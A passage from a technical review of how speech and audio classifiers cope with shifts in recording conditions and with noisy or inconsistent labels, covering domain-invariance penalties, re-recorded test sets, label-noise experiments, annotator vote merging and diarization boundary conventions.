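The pooled rows test the popular idea that a classifier will work under a new recording condition if its encoder produces the same vectors under all the training conditions. Derrida and colleagues trained on 1,500 clips from each of three conditions and tested on the fourth. Plain pooled training minimises the average error over all 4,500 clips. Two other methods add a penalty for vectors that differ between conditions.

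Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far apart two sets of vectors are. Comparing their plain averages would miss differences in spread or shape, so MMD maps each vector z to a much longer vector φ(z) and takes the distance between the averages of those. Nobody has to compute φ, because the squared distance depends only on the similarities k(z, z′) = φ(z)·φ(z′):

MMD² = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)].

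Here a and a′ are random vectors from one condition, b and b′ are from the other, and E is the average. The result is positive if vectors from the same condition resemble each other more than they resemble vectors from the other condition. With the common Gaussian similarity, which falls off with distance, the result is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Training adds this quantity to the classification loss for every pair of source conditions.

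A domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) uses a second head that predicts the recording condition from the vector. Training reduces the error of both heads, but reverses the sign of the condition head's gradient before it reaches the encoder. The encoder thus minimises L(language) − γL(condition), where γ sets the strength of the penalty. If this works, the vectors still identify the language but no longer indicate whether the clip had wind in it.

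Neither MMD nor DANN was reliably better than plain pooling. Averaged over the four held-out conditions, accuracy was 85.8% for both plain pooling and MMD, and 86.4% for DANN. Compared with plain pooling, MMD was 2.3 points more accurate on clipping and 3.5 points less accurate on wind. In babble, all three were less accurate than the classifier trained only on clean speech. Pooling was mainly useful for avoiding a bad choice of training condition. On wind, plain pooling scored 75.2%, compared with an average of 68.5% for the three classifiers trained on a single other condition. Choosing hyperparameters with labelled clips from the held-out condition, which a real user wouldn't have, raised the average for plain pooling only from 85.8% to 86.6%.

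Earlier work on image classification had found the same result. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), carefully tuned pooled training matches or beats the prominent specialised methods under standardised tests. However, *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024) reports that specialised methods beat pooled training by up to 10% on images that the pretrained network represents poorly.

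One likely reason for the weak results is that the penalties only make the training conditions resemble each other, and nothing makes an unseen condition resemble them. *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization* (2024) adds that the unseen condition may be no harder than the training ones, in which case matching has no gap to close. MMD can do more when unlabelled target audio is available. Duroselle, Jouvet and Illina (2020) used such audio in *Unsupervised regularization of the embedding extractor for robust language identification* and matched the performance of supervised training across telephone and radio channels.

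In *Towards Microphone-Invariant Speech Representations for Transformer-Based Voice Disorder Detection*, Ewert, Putze and colleagues (2026) imitated 20 smartphone microphones by filtering studio recordings through each phone's measured response. A wav2vec 2.0 classifier fine-tuned to detect voice disorders had an unweighted average recall (UAR) of 84.0% on the original recordings, 81.3% on average across the phones and 71.5% on the worst phone, which strongly weakens sound between 500 and 2,000 Hz. Switching microphones changed 10% of the predictions on average, but UAR fell by only 2.7 points because some of the changes corrected earlier mistakes.

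Ewert and colleagues then penalised any difference between the vectors for a clip and its phone-filtered copy. After training with ten of the phones, the classifier recovered 7.1 of the 12.5 points lost on the worst phone, which was not among the ten. On unseen phones, the improvement was nearly twice that from using the filtered clips as ordinary extra training data. The penalty also closed 22% more of the gap on average than an adversarial method did.

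The pairing may explain why this worked. Two versions of one clip differ only in the microphone, so the penalty removes only what the microphone changed. Derrida and colleagues assigned each speaker to a single condition, so MMD and DANN compared groups of different people. Making those groups alike can also erase differences unrelated to recording. However, the two studies used different tasks and distortions, so the findings of one may not hold for the other.

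### 126 languages and an unfamiliar codec

Derrida and colleagues repeated their experiment on MMS-LID-126, a much larger system that identifies 126 languages. They tested it on FLEURS, a corpus of read sentences, and on YouTube recordings from VoxLingua107. They also added two degradations, everyday background noise and the old low-rate speech codec LPC-10, which reduces each short stretch of speech to ten filter coefficients, a pitch and a loudness.

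On FLEURS, the released system scored 96.4% on clean speech, 90.1% with clipping, 84.2% in everyday noise, 79.1% in babble and 71.4% through the codec. Wind lowered its score only to 96.1%, although it had lowered the small classifier's by over 20 points. The difficulty of a condition therefore depends on the classifier, and a ranking of distortions from one system may not hold for another. The larger encoder and its more varied training data could both explain the difference.

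Unlike wind, the codec caused mostly transfer loss in the four-language experiment. The version of the system that Derrida and colleagues fine-tuned on clean speech fell from 95.6% on clean speech to 61.8% on coded speech, while a version fine-tuned on coded speech reached 92.2%. Of the 33.8-point drop, 3.4 points were difficulty and 30.4 were transfer loss. The codec apparently preserves most of what identifies a language but makes the speech sound unlike anything in the clean training data.

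Training on clean, babble and clipped speech together did not improve accuracy on coded speech over the released system. Accuracy was 68.7% with plain pooling, 70.1% with MMD and 68.6% with DANN. On everyday noise, which was also missing from the training data, the same pooled training reached 88.9%, against 89.4% for a version trained on that noise, probably because babble is a similar enough distortion. Results on the YouTube recordings followed the same pattern. Training on coded speech lowered accuracy in babble to 68.0%, compared with 76.9% after training on clean speech.

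A test with added noise can overstate a classifier's robustness if the noise is too similar to the noise it was trained on. In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Speech Command Recognition Models to Noise*, Baranger and Maison (2025) trained 40 networks of various sizes to recognise short spoken commands, then tested them on the same clips with and without noise. The table shows the error rates of the best networks that used spectrograms as input.

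| Training audio | Clean test | Noises used in training | Other noises from the same collection | Noises from a public collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2.7% | 13.2% | 15.0% | 12.5% |
| Noisy | 2.1% | 4.8% | 5.5% | 6.1% |

The public collection was the easiest of the three noisy tests for the network trained on clean speech and the hardest for the one trained on noise. Noise training cut the error by 64% on the familiar noises and by 51% on the public ones. Baranger and Maison conclude that nobody should evaluate a classifier on the noises used to train it. They also found that noise training raised the error on command words from another corpus, Common Voice, from 2.8% to 5.4%, while a network that combined noise training with features from a frozen HuBERT encoder had an error of 2.0%.

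### Playing the clips into real microphones

A simulation contains only the distortions that its designers thought of. The alternative is to play the test clips through a loudspeaker and re-record them on another device, which keeps the labels and uses a real microphone.

In *Libri-Adapt*, Mathur, Kawsar and colleagues (2020) used this method on a large scale for speech recognition. They played 100 hours of English audiobook speech through a studio loudspeaker in a quiet room and recorded it with six microphones at once from 15 cm away. They then fine-tuned a recogniser, DeepSpeech2, separately on each microphone's recordings and measured each resulting model's word error rate (wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words spoken) on recordings from all six microphones.

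The recogniser trained on a good Shure microphone had an error rate of 10.2% on that microphone and 25.0% on the Matrix Voice, a small array for hobby computers that processes the sound it records. Training on the Matrix Voice itself gave 13.1%, so 2.9 points of the 14.8-point rise came from the Matrix Voice being harder, and the other 11.9 were transfer loss from training on a different microphone. The transfer loss was only 2.4 points when the recogniser was trained on the Matrix Voice and tested on the Shure. As with wind and babble, the harder condition was the better one to train on.

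The studio loudspeaker affects all six recordings in the same way, so comparisons between microphones are fair, but the absolute error rates don't apply to people speaking into them. Word errors don't translate directly into classification errors, because a classifier that averages over a whole clip can still be right when a few words are garbled. Libri-Adapt's accent comparisons are less well controlled because its British and Indian speech comes from a synthesiser with only five or six voices, so the voices change along with the accent.

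Among more recent studies that re-recorded data for classifiers, the largest drop in performance came in an emotion experiment by Grágeda, Busso and colleagues (2025), *Speech emotion recognition in real static and dynamic human-robot interaction scenarios*. They replayed the whole MSP-Podcast test set, more than 32 hours, to a robot two metres away while two other loudspeakers played noise. Their wav2vec 2.0 model predicts ratings of arousal, dominance and valence, and its mean concordance with the raters fell from 0.541 on the original clips to 0.348 on the re-recorded ones. Valence fell most, from 0.518 to 0.242. Grágeda and colleagues attribute this to its greater dependence on the words, which are harder to make out across a room.

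They also tested whether scores on simulated recordings predict scores on real ones. After combining the signals from the robot's four microphones, they trained the model on podcast clips with simulated room echo and noise. It scored 0.434 on simulated test clips and 0.445 on the real re-recordings, so the simulation predicted the real score well. However, they had measured the echoes in the same room with the same robot, which few users can do for a target corpus. An older model that used hand-designed features scored 0.324 on the simulated clips and 0.272 on the real ones.

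A less specific simulation can understate how much real recording conditions lower accuracy. *MicAugment* (2020) tested a keyword classifier that was right on 95.7% of the original clips. The classifier's accuracy fell to 91.8% when software imitated other microphones, and to 88.3% on clips replayed through a laptop's loudspeakers and recorded with its built-in microphone. The laptop was not one of the imitated devices, and its loudspeakers added distortion, so the 3.5-point gap is not entirely due to flaws in the simulation.

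In fake-speech detection, re-recording clips harmed a detector more than adding noise did. Müller, Kawa and colleagues (2025), in *Replay Attacks Against Audio Deepfake Detection*, re-recorded genuine and synthetic speech with 109 combinations of loudspeaker and microphone. The equal error rate (EER) of their best detector rose from 4.7% to 18.2%. Adding artificial noise to the original clips changed its accuracy by at most about three points on any type of clip. That noise was mild (15 to 40 dB below the speech), so the comparison does not show that noise is harmless. But a robustness test that used only this noise would have missed most of the errors caused by re-recording.

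### What speakers do in noise

Replayed or artificially degraded speech lacks the Lombard effect, the involuntary change in how people speak in noisy places, because the speakers did not hear the noise. *Noise-Aware Lombard Speech Synthesis via Flow-GRPO for Intelligibility Optimization* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) lists the changes as higher pitch, longer vowels, shifted vowel resonances and relatively more energy at high frequencies.

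In *Investigating the Lombard Effect Influence on End-to-End Audio-Visual Speech Recognition*, Ma, Petridis and Pantic (2019) measured how much this matters for speech recognition. They used clean recordings of 54 people reading sentences both in quiet and while hearing loud noise through headphones (Lombard speech), then added the same kinds of noise to both sets. For a recogniser trained on ordinary speech with added noise, the usual test on the same kind of speech overestimated performance on Lombard speech at signal-to-noise ratios above −3 dB and underestimated it below that. Derrida and colleagues used ratios on both sides of that point, so even the direction of the bias in their results is uncertain. The crossover point came from a recogniser with a small, fixed vocabulary, so it probably differs for language identification.

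Distance and vocal effort also change together when people call across a room. Tuttösí, Dhillon and colleagues (2025) collected smartphone recordings of spoken and shouted emotional speech at several distances in *BERSting at the Screams*. Speech recognition got worse with distance, but emotion recognition was poor even close to the phone, so better microphone placement alone would not fix emotion recognition.

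### Labels that may not survive the degradation

Keeping the labels fixed also assumes that they still apply, which is less safe for emotion than for language. The MSP-Podcast raters heard the original clips, while the robot recorded them across a noisy room, and raters listening to the robot's recordings might have given different answers. The drop in performance that Grágeda and colleagues report therefore measures how much worse the model gets at recovering the original ratings. Human listeners may not be able to infer those ratings from the same audio.

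Studies of fake speech differ on how to label a genuine recording that has been replayed and re-recorded. Müller and colleagues still count it as genuine. *EchoFake* (Zhang, Huang and Ren, 2025) puts it in a separate class that a detector should catch, because a fraudster could replay a victim's real voice.

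## Experiments that change the training labels, and remedies for weak labels

The opposite experiment keeps the recordings fixed and changes the labels. An experimenter trains one classifier on hand-corrected labels and another on automatic labels for the same clips, then compares their scores on one test set. If people have checked the test labels, any gap comes from the training labels. Otherwise, the classifier with the worse training labels may score higher because the test labels contain the same errors.

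### Human and automatic phone labels on the same audio

Metzger and colleagues ran the cleanest experiment of this kind in June 2026. They trained a model to transcribe the sounds of English speech, using 41 hours of audio from seven corpora with expert phonetic labels. They then replaced a quarter, half, three quarters or all of those labels with the output of a grapheme-to-phoneme (G2P) program, which predicts the sounds from the written transcript, and retrained the model each time. The 14 hours of test speech came from other speakers and had expert labels throughout.

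They measured the weighted phone feature error rate. A plain phone error rate counts every wrong sound as one error, so writing "b" for "p" counts the same as writing "a" for "p". It also penalises a model whose phone alphabet differs from that of the test set. The weighted rate scores each substitution by the number of articulatory features, such as voicing or tongue position, that differ between the two sounds, and divides the total by the length of the reference transcript. Writing "b" for "p" then adds little to the rate, because the two differ only in voicing. A weighted rate of 3% can therefore mean that far more than 3% of the sounds are slightly wrong.

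On the same audio, the error was 3.4% (95% interval 3.3 to 3.5) with human labels only and 5.5% (5.4 to 5.7) with automatic labels only, about 60% higher.

Metzger and colleagues tested the usual defence of automatic labels, that they are cheap enough to collect in bulk, by repeating the runs with a model first trained on 5,300 further hours of automatically labelled speech. The extra training helped when fewer than 20 to 30 hours of human labels followed, lowering the error by up to 4 points on speech from people with aphasia. With more human labels, it made no significant difference and often raised the error slightly. Their best recipe skipped G2P labels and went from unlabelled speech to multilingual speech recognition to human phone labels. Its error averaged 3.5% over the five test corpora. An earlier system trained on the 5,300 automatic hours alone averaged 7.8%, and another with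 only 2.3 hours of human phone labels reached 8.1%.

The 20-to-30-hour mark probably depends on whose speech the training audio contains. Nearly two thirds of it comes from Buckeye, which has 40 speakers from Ohio, and a more varied collection might reach the same point with fewer hours.

Human labels also helped some test corpora more than others. On TIMIT, a corpus of Argentinian learners of English and the aphasic speech, at most ten more hours of human labels lowered the error significantly, by up to 5 points. On Mandarin, Italian and German learners it took at least 20 hours. Metzger and colleagues attribute this to narrow transcription in the first group and broad transcription in the second, but their own overview lists the aphasic corpus as broadly transcribed. A simpler explanation is that human labels help most where people depart furthest from the dictionary. For the Mandarin learners,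 the G2P labels had a lower error (2.3%) than the best model's output (3.7%), so human training labels had little to correct.

Some of the advantage of human labels may come from shared annotation conventions, since four of the five test corpora also supplied training clips and the model could learn their annotators' habits. However, human labels also significantly outperformed automatic ones on the fifth corpus, which contains the Italian and German learners and was absent from training.

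The 20-to-30-hour mark does not apply to classifiers, because phone transcription produces a sequence of sounds, whereas a classifier gives one category per clip or frame. An hour of phonetic annotation contains tens of thousands of labelled sounds, but an hour of emotion clips contains several hundred labels. The reason the extra automatic labels stopped helping should still apply. A G2P program makes the same mistake whenever the same word occurs, so a model trained on its output learns the mistake, and more hours only repeat it. A speech recogniser whose word times are always early makes the same sort of error.

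### Random errors and consistent errors

Errors without a pattern do much less harm. In *From Weak Labels to Strong Results*, Attia, Demszky and colleagues (2025) damaged the transcripts of a 540-hour corpus of TED talks and fine-tuned a wav2vec 2.0 speech recogniser on them. In one version, they deleted, repeated or replaced roughly three words in ten and gave half of the sentences wrong start or end points. In the other, they misspelled or deleted every word. The table shows the word error rate on test talks with undamaged transcripts.

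| Share of training sentences damaged | Scattered mistakes | Every word wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| 25% | 7.5% | 12.7% |
| 50% | 7.9% | 46.7% |
| 75% | 8.8% | 72.5% |
| 100% | 9.7% | 80.4% |

Scattered mistakes in every training sentence worsened results by only 2.3 points, because the mistakes in a given word vary and its correct form remains the most common. When every word is wrong, the correct form is no longer the most common. A separate language model, which scores plausible word sequences higher, cut the error rate from 46.7% to 10.6%, but a classifier of emotions or filled pauses has no comparable second source to correct it.

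Prinz, Flexer and Widmer (2020), in *The Impact of Label Noise on a Music Tagger*, ran the equivalent test on a classifier. They trained a network on 825 clips to recognise 12 kinds of musical sound, replacing a growing share of the correct tags with random wrong ones, and tested it on 712 clips with carefully checked labels. They measured mean average precision, which ranks the test clips by score for each class and averages the precision at every correct clip. It was 0.767 with clean labels and 0.736 with half of them wrong, the first significant drop. With 70% wrong, it was 0.638, far above the 0.265 from shuffled labels.

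Given enough clips, a network's highest score still goes to the right class when most labels are wrong, provided the errors are random. If a share r of the labels is wrong and each wrong label is a random pick from the other K − 1 classes, a violin clip has the label "violin" with probability 1 − r and any particular wrong label with probability r/(K − 1). The correct label stays the most common as long as r is below (K − 1)/K, which is 92% for 12 classes. With 12 classes and r = 0.70, the correct label has a probability of 30% and each wrong one about 6%. When Prinz and colleagues made every label wrong, the AUC fell to 0.388, worse than guessing, because the network had learned which class each sound did not belong to.

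Random label errors can lower confidence scores even when the ranking of examples is preserved. With 70% random errors, training pushes the score for the correct class towards 0.30 instead of 1, so a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would miss almost every positive example. Average precision and AUC don't reveal this because neither uses a fixed threshold.

### Merging annotators' votes

Emotion labels come from raters' votes, and the rule for merging the votes determines both a clip's label and whether the clip stays in the corpus. *Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition* (Chou, 2024) compares three rules. The majority rule keeps a clip only if one emotion gets more than half of the votes, and the plurality rule keeps it only if one emotion gets more votes than any other. Chou's all-inclusive rule keeps every clip and can use each emotion's share of the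 votes as the label.

| Five votes | Majority | Plurality | All-inclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 neutral, 1 angry, 1 sad | neutral | neutral | 0.6 neutral, 0.2 angry, 0.2 sad |
| 2 neutral, 1 happy, 1 angry, 1 sad | discard | neutral | 0.4 neutral, 0.2 for each of the others |
| 2 neutral, 2 angry, 1 sad | discard | discard | 0.4 neutral, 0.4 angry, 0.2 sad |

On MSP-Podcast, the majority rule discards 45% of the clips and the plurality rule 20%. On the acted dialogues of MSP-Improv, another English corpus, the rules discard 9% and 5%, respectively. If a classifier is trained on one corpus and tested on the other, applying the majority rule to both therefore produces very different selections of clips for training and testing.

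Chou trained classifiers under each rule on four English corpora, including these two, and tested them on held-out clips from the same corpus. Across the tests, training on all the clips gave higher F1 scores, averaged over the emotions, than training on either filtered selection. This advantage may come from having more training data rather than better labels. In the MSP-Podcast training set, the majority rule keeps about 32,800 of 63,076 clips, so the classifier trained on all the clips had nearly twice as many. Training the classifiers on equal numbers of clips would separate the two explanations.

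Merged labels hide differences between individual annotators. Chou also trained a separate classifier on the labels of each of five IEMOCAP annotators and tested it against the majority label. One recognised 87% of the neutral clips and 5% of the sad ones, while another recognised 8% of the neutral clips and 77% of the happy ones. Combining all five with two classifiers trained on merged labels gave a UAR of 61.5%, compared with 58.6% for those two alone.

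*More Similar than Dissimilar* (2025) uses differences between annotators to adapt a classifier to a new corpus, for example from MSP-Podcast to MSP-Improv. The model predicts activation and valence ratings from frozen WavLM vectors and vectors computed from the transcript. The paper compares a version trained on each clip's average rating with one that has a separate output head for each of 1,998 MSP-Podcast annotators. Without labels from the new corpus, the second version can only average the predictions of all its heads. With a few ratings from each new annotator, the matching method picks the head that best predicts those ratings and uses it for that annotator.

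The table gives the concordance with the average rating on each new corpus. The last column is for the average-rating model after it was fully fine-tuned on that corpus.

| New corpus | Rating | Trained on averages | All heads averaged | Matched heads | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP-Improv | activation | 0.479 | 0.548 | 0.610 | 0.586 |
| MSP-Improv | valence | 0.466 | 0.517 | 0.538 | 0.597 |
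| IEMOCAP | activation | 0.629 | 0.601 | 0.631 | 0.695 |
| IEMOCAP | valence | 0.505 | 0.504 | 0.516 | 0.678 |
| MuSE | activation | 0.619 | 0.620 | 0.719 | 0.637 |
| MuSE | valence | 0.544 | 0.611 | 0.625 | 0.655 |

The first two columns of scores use the same audio and ratings and differ only in whether the ratings are averaged before training or the predictions are averaged after it. On MSP-Podcast itself this made little difference (for activation, 0.599 with averaging before training and 0.588 after), but on MSP-Improv averaging after training raised scores by 0.07 for activation and 0.05 for valence. Matching added more, especially for activation, and 15 to 20 ratings per annotator were usually enough.

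Matching may correct for recording differences as well as annotation shift, because picking the best of 1,998 heads on clips from the new corpus is a mild form of training on that corpus. The choice of head was fairly stable across repeated runs, but this doesn't show whether the head suits only the annotation or the recordings too. Randomly assigned heads scored only 0.438 for activation on MSP-Improv, so having many heads does not by itself explain the gain. The test labels in all these emotion tests are the raters' own opinions, which nobody can verify as a phonetician can verify a pause.

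### Unverified clips from another source

Many projects have a small verified set and a large unverified one, and the two often come from different places. *Audio Tagging with Noisy Labels and Minimal Supervision* (Fonseca, Plakal and colleagues, 2019) describes the classic test case, FSDKaggle2019, a public competition dataset for recognising 80 everyday sounds. It has 4,970 clips with human-confirmed labels from the sound-sharing site Freesound, and 19,815 clips from the soundtracks of Flickr videos. To label the Flickr clips, the dataset's creators took the 300 videos that a pretrained classifier scored highest for each class, then cut a random slice of up to 15 seconds from each video. A clip labelled "bark" may therefore contain no bark, even if a dog barks elsewhere in the video.

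The 4,481 test clips come from Freesound, and people checked them for missing labels as well as wrong ones. The score is the precision of the ranking down to each correct label, averaged over all correct labels. For example, if a clip's two correct labels rank first and third, their precisions are 1 and 2/3.

| Training of the baseline network | Score |
|---|---|
| Verified clips only | 0.542 |
| Unverified clips only | 0.312 |
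| Both together | 0.522 |
| Unverified first, then verified | 0.546 |
| The same, with unverified classes weighted by usefulness | 0.561 |

Adding four times as many clips lowered the score unless the network finished training on the verified clips, and then the score rose by only 0.004. The weighted version scored higher, at 0.561, but its weights seem to come from class scores on the test clips, so that figure is probably a little high.

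The low score from the unverified clips has two possible causes. Their labels are often wrong, and they also sound different, because people upload to Freesound to share a sound, while a Flickr video contains whatever the camera microphone picked up. Fonseca and colleagues attribute the low score to a considerable difference between the sources, but none of their runs changes only the source or only the label quality.

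Prinz and colleagues tried to estimate the amount of label noise using their 12 musical classes, which come from this dataset. Training on 3,142 unverified clips gave an average precision of 0.665, close to the 0.638 from training on verified clips with 70% of the labels corrupted. They concluded that perhaps 70% of the unverified labels are wrong, but said they could not tell how much the change of source contributed.

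Their other figures suggest that it contributed a good deal. The comparison was between 3,142 unverified clips and 825 corrupted ones. When Prinz and colleagues cut the unverified set to 825 clips, its score fell to 0.587, so with equal numbers of clips, the Flickr audio gave worse results than Freesound audio with 70% random label errors. Either more than 70% of the Flickr labels are wrong, or the recordings account for some of the loss. Real errors also follow patterns, such as when a pretrained classifier confuses two similar instruments, and these do more damage than the random replacements in the simulation.

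### Filtering and replacing suspect labels

A common remedy is to train on an unverified label only if it matches a classifier's prediction. In *Audio Tagging by Cross Filtering Noisy Labels*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2020) trained two networks on different representations of the same sound, one a spectrogram on a pitch-like scale and the other a transform with finer detail at low frequencies. After each pass through the data, unverified clips whose labels match one network's top prediction join the other network's trusted set. This exchange keeps a network from reinforcing its own mistakes. A cap on clips per class, which rises during training, prevents common classes from dominating the trusted set. The remaining clips still contribute through a separate output head, with a loss function that gives less weight to badly fitting labels.

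On the verified FSDKaggle2019 test clips, the filter raised the score from 0.7025 to 0.7195. The gain is modest but consistent, with a standard deviation of about 0.003 across five training splits. Without the filter, the same system scored about 0.16 above Fonseca and colleagues' baseline because of a newer network, altered copies of the training clips, the separate output head and other changes. The system scored 0.7071 with an alternative filter, in which two networks exchange the clips they fit most easily.

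The filter may partly select for recording conditions. In FSDKaggle2018, where the verified and unverified clips both came from Freesound, it accepted about 3,000 of 5,800 unverified clips. In FSDKaggle2019, where the unverified clips came from Flickr, it accepted about 4,000 of 19,815. Zhu and colleagues infer from this that the unverified 2018 clips resemble the verified ones more closely. The networks are likely to misclassify a correctly labelled Flickr clip if its sound is unfamiliar, and the filter would then leave it out.

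Another remedy replaces the labels. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *AudioSet-R*, relabelled part of AudioSet, a Google collection of about two million ten-second clips in 527 sound classes. An audio language model described each clip, a text model proposed labels from the description, and another text model mapped these to the official classes. A fourth model discarded labels that matched the audio poorly. They relabelled both the training and test clips this way, then trained five networks on each set of labels. The table gives the networks' mean average precision.

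| Network | Old training labels, old test labels | Old training, new test | New training, old test | New training, new test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSAST | 0.253 | 0.260 | 0.247 | 0.299 |
| AudioMAE | 0.341 | 0.312 | 0.292 | 0.343 |
| AST | 0.098 | 0.108 | 0.094 | 0.131 |
| CNN6 | 0.253 | 0.231 | 0.214 | 0.262 |
| CNN14 | 0.263 | 0.234 | 0.223 | 0.269 |

Every network scored higher when trained and tested on the new labels than when trained and tested on the old ones, which Sun and colleagues present as proof that the new labels are better. But every network trained on the new labels also scored lower on the old test labels than its counterpart trained on the old ones, which they attribute to errors in the old test labels. The results fit equally well with two different labelling schemes that networks can learn, neither of them closer to the truth. Sun and colleagues also point out that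 two networks trained on the old labels, SSAST and AST, scored higher on the new test labels than on the old ones, but the other three scored lower.

Experts listened to only a small sample of clips, from two groups of classes, to compare the full description procedure with a simpler one. The test labels therefore remain unverified, and they came from the same models that labelled the training clips. Correcting the labels of a few hundred test clips by hand could settle which set is better.

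### Weak labels first, accurate labels after

If a small amount of accurate annotation is available, the order of training matters. Attia and colleagues had 5,000 hours of recorded mathematics lessons from American elementary schools, with transcripts not made for speech recognition. The transcribers had paraphrased, left out all names and marked intelligible passages as unintelligible, and the timestamps could be off by tens of seconds. A forced aligner corrected some of the timestamps. People then transcribed 13 hours accurately, ten for training and three for testing. The table shows word error rates on the three test hours and on a second classroom corpus, MPT.

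| Training transcripts | Lessons | MPT |
|---|---|---|
| TED talks | 55.8% | 55.1% |
| 5,000 weak hours of lessons | 36.2% | 50.8% |
| 10 accurate hours of lessons | 21.1% | 31.5% |
| 10 accurate hours, plus 40 hours transcribed by a model | 17.5% | 27.4% |
| 5,000 weak hours, then 10 accurate hours of TED talks | 25.6% | 42.6% |
| 5,000 weak hours, then 10 accurate hours of lessons | 16.5% | 25.1% |

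Training on ten hours of accurate transcripts gave an error 15 points lower than training on 5,000 hours of weak ones, and training on the weak hours first and the accurate ones afterwards lowered it further. The recogniser trained only on weak transcripts skipped whole stretches of clear speech, as the transcribers had. Ten hours of accurate TED transcripts corrected much of this, although they contain no classroom speech. They lowered the error by 10.6 points, compared with 19.7 for accurate lesson transcripts. About half of the improvement therefore came from training on complete transcripts, which corrects an annotation shift, and the rest required accurate transcripts of lessons.

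The advantage over the model-transcribed hours is less certain. It is 0.9 points on the lessons, and the three test hours cover only four classrooms and seem to have been used for validation too. The 2.3-point gain on MPT makes the advantage more credible.

In the TED experiment, Attia and colleagues fine-tuned each recogniser that had been trained on damaged labels on ten minutes of accurately transcribed speech. The error fell from 46.7% to 13.3% when half of the original training sentences had every word wrong, and from 80.4% to 43.9% when all of them did. A recogniser trained only on the ten minutes learned nothing usable. Heavily damaged labels can therefore still teach an encoder something about speech, although a recogniser with an error of 43.9% is of little use.

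An older result from speech detection seems to show the same remedy having a larger effect. Lebourdais, Mariotte and colleagues (2023), in *Joint speech and overlap detection*, trained a classifier to label each audio frame as silence, one speaker or several speakers at once. They trained one version on ALLIES, 328 hours of French broadcasts whose annotation had errors and mixed conventions. They trained another on DIHARD, 34 hours from varied settings, and then on six hours of ALLIES debates with careful, uniform annotation. On ALLIES test broadcasts, the F1 for detecting speech was 89.2% for the first version and 99.8% for the second. For detecting overlapping speakers, it was 75.4% and 75.0%.

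The 10.6-point gain is weaker evidence than it looks. A simpler detector that only separated speech from silence scored 99.8% after training on the same faulty ALLIES labels, so the errors harmed only the three-way version, and perhaps only that training run. If 90% of the broadcast frames contain speech, a program that marks every frame as speech would have an F1 of 94.7%, so the score of 89.2% suggests that something went wrong in training. Lebourdais and colleagues also didn't test training on DIHARD and on the six hours separately. They report problems in the manual segmentation of ALLIES and advise caution with its results, so the test labels aren't fully reliable either.

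### Where speech starts and stops

Labels that suit one task, such as speech recognition, can be wrong for another, such as speaker diarization (marking who speaks when). Horiguchi, Tawara and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Really Repurpose Multi-Speaker ASR Corpus for Speaker Diarization?*, compared the annotation rules of ten corpora. Corpora made for diarization typically end a speech segment at any pause longer than 200 to 300 ms. Those made for speech recognition keep a sentence whole even if the speaker pauses, and annotators of AMI, a corpus of English meetings, added 250 to 500 ms of silence at both ends of each segment.

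One study measured how much tight and loose labels differ by re-marking the speech in AMI with forced alignment, which gives tight boundaries, and scoring the result against the original loose labels. The diarization error rate adds up missed speech, false speech and speech given to the wrong person, as a share of the speech in the reference. Although the tight and loose labels describe the same recordings, the error rate was 24.6% on the AMI test set and 14.4% on AliMeeting, a corpus of Mandarin meetings. A widely used diarization program scores 18.8% on AMI's headset recordings, so a detector with perfect tight boundaries would rank below it. Ignoring short stretches around each boundary, the usual allowance for imprecise labels, barely reduced the error because most of the disagreement comes from pauses inside segments.

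Models trained on a mixture of loosely and tightly annotated corpora learned each corpus's labeling convention, which made their boundaries unpredictable on new audio. Forced alignment removes the problem, but it needs a separate microphone for each speaker, which recordings from video platforms don't have. Filtering by confidence wouldn't help, because a model can predict from context that a loosely annotated pause will be labeled as speech. It would give that label high confidence, so a filter that removes low-confidence labels would keep it.

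Horiguchi, Delcroix and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Boundary Prediction in Speaker Diarization Using Causal—Anticausal Consistency*, tighten speech labels that include silence around speech and during pauses. They train one model that sees only past audio and another that sees only future audio. The first cannot add silence before speech begins, because it has no access to the speech that follows, and the second cannot add silence after speech ends. In a pause, the first cannot tell whether the speaker will continue, and the second cannot tell whether the speaker was already talking. The method averages their probabilities and keeps a speech label only where the average reaches 0.5, which trims the padding and removes pauses from the labels. If this would remove more than half of an annotated segment, the method restores the segment. The two models then train on the tightened labels and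 tighten them further at each step, and an ordinary model finally trains on the result.

The table gives diarization error rates for the better of the two encoders and the tightening variant with the lowest error on most of the corpora.

| Test corpus | Test labels | Loose training labels | Tightened by the method | Tightened by forced alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMI, headsets | forced alignment | 34.9% | 19.1% | 14.8% |
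| AMI, distant microphone | forced alignment | 38.5% | 23.6% | 19.5% |
| AliMeeting | forced alignment | 27.7% | 23.8% | 20.6% |
| DIHARD III | the corpus's own tight labels | 29.9% | 25.3% | 26.1% |

The gains on AMI are the largest, but they were measured against test labels made by the same forced alignment that supplied the ideal training labels, without hand correction. DIHARD III is a fairer test because it was absent from training and has its own tight annotation. There the method gained 4.6 points with this encoder and 2.9 with the other.

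Speech recognition provides a check that doesn't depend on boundary labels. Horiguchi and colleagues passed the detected segments from the distant AMI microphone to two recognisers and compared the output with the meeting transcripts. With a recogniser that takes the diarization as an input, the word error rate was 28.3% after training on loose labels, 26.7% with the tightening variant in the table and 25.9% with forced alignment. With a recogniser that first separates the speakers using eight microphones, the rates were 30.3%, 30.2% and 28.6%. A more cautious variant, which trims only where neither model detects a speaker, did better than the one in the table on both recognisers, at 26.3% and 29.4%, despite a higher diarization error on AMI. The method still needed accurate labels for its validation clips to decide when to stop training.

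## Tests that remove the speech to expose recording artefacts

Differences in recording conditions are most dangerous when they correlate with the labels. In clinical corpora, researchers often record patients in a hospital and healthy controls elsewhere with other equipment. A classifier can then score well by recognising the room or the microphone, a shortcut like the one in the pooled depression corpora. Suppose a corpus has equal numbers of patients and controls, and 90% of the patients but only 10% of the controls were recorded in a hospital room. A program that detects the hospital room and ignores the speech would be right 90% of the time. On a balanced corpus recorded entirely in hospitals, it would label everyone a patient and be right half of the time.

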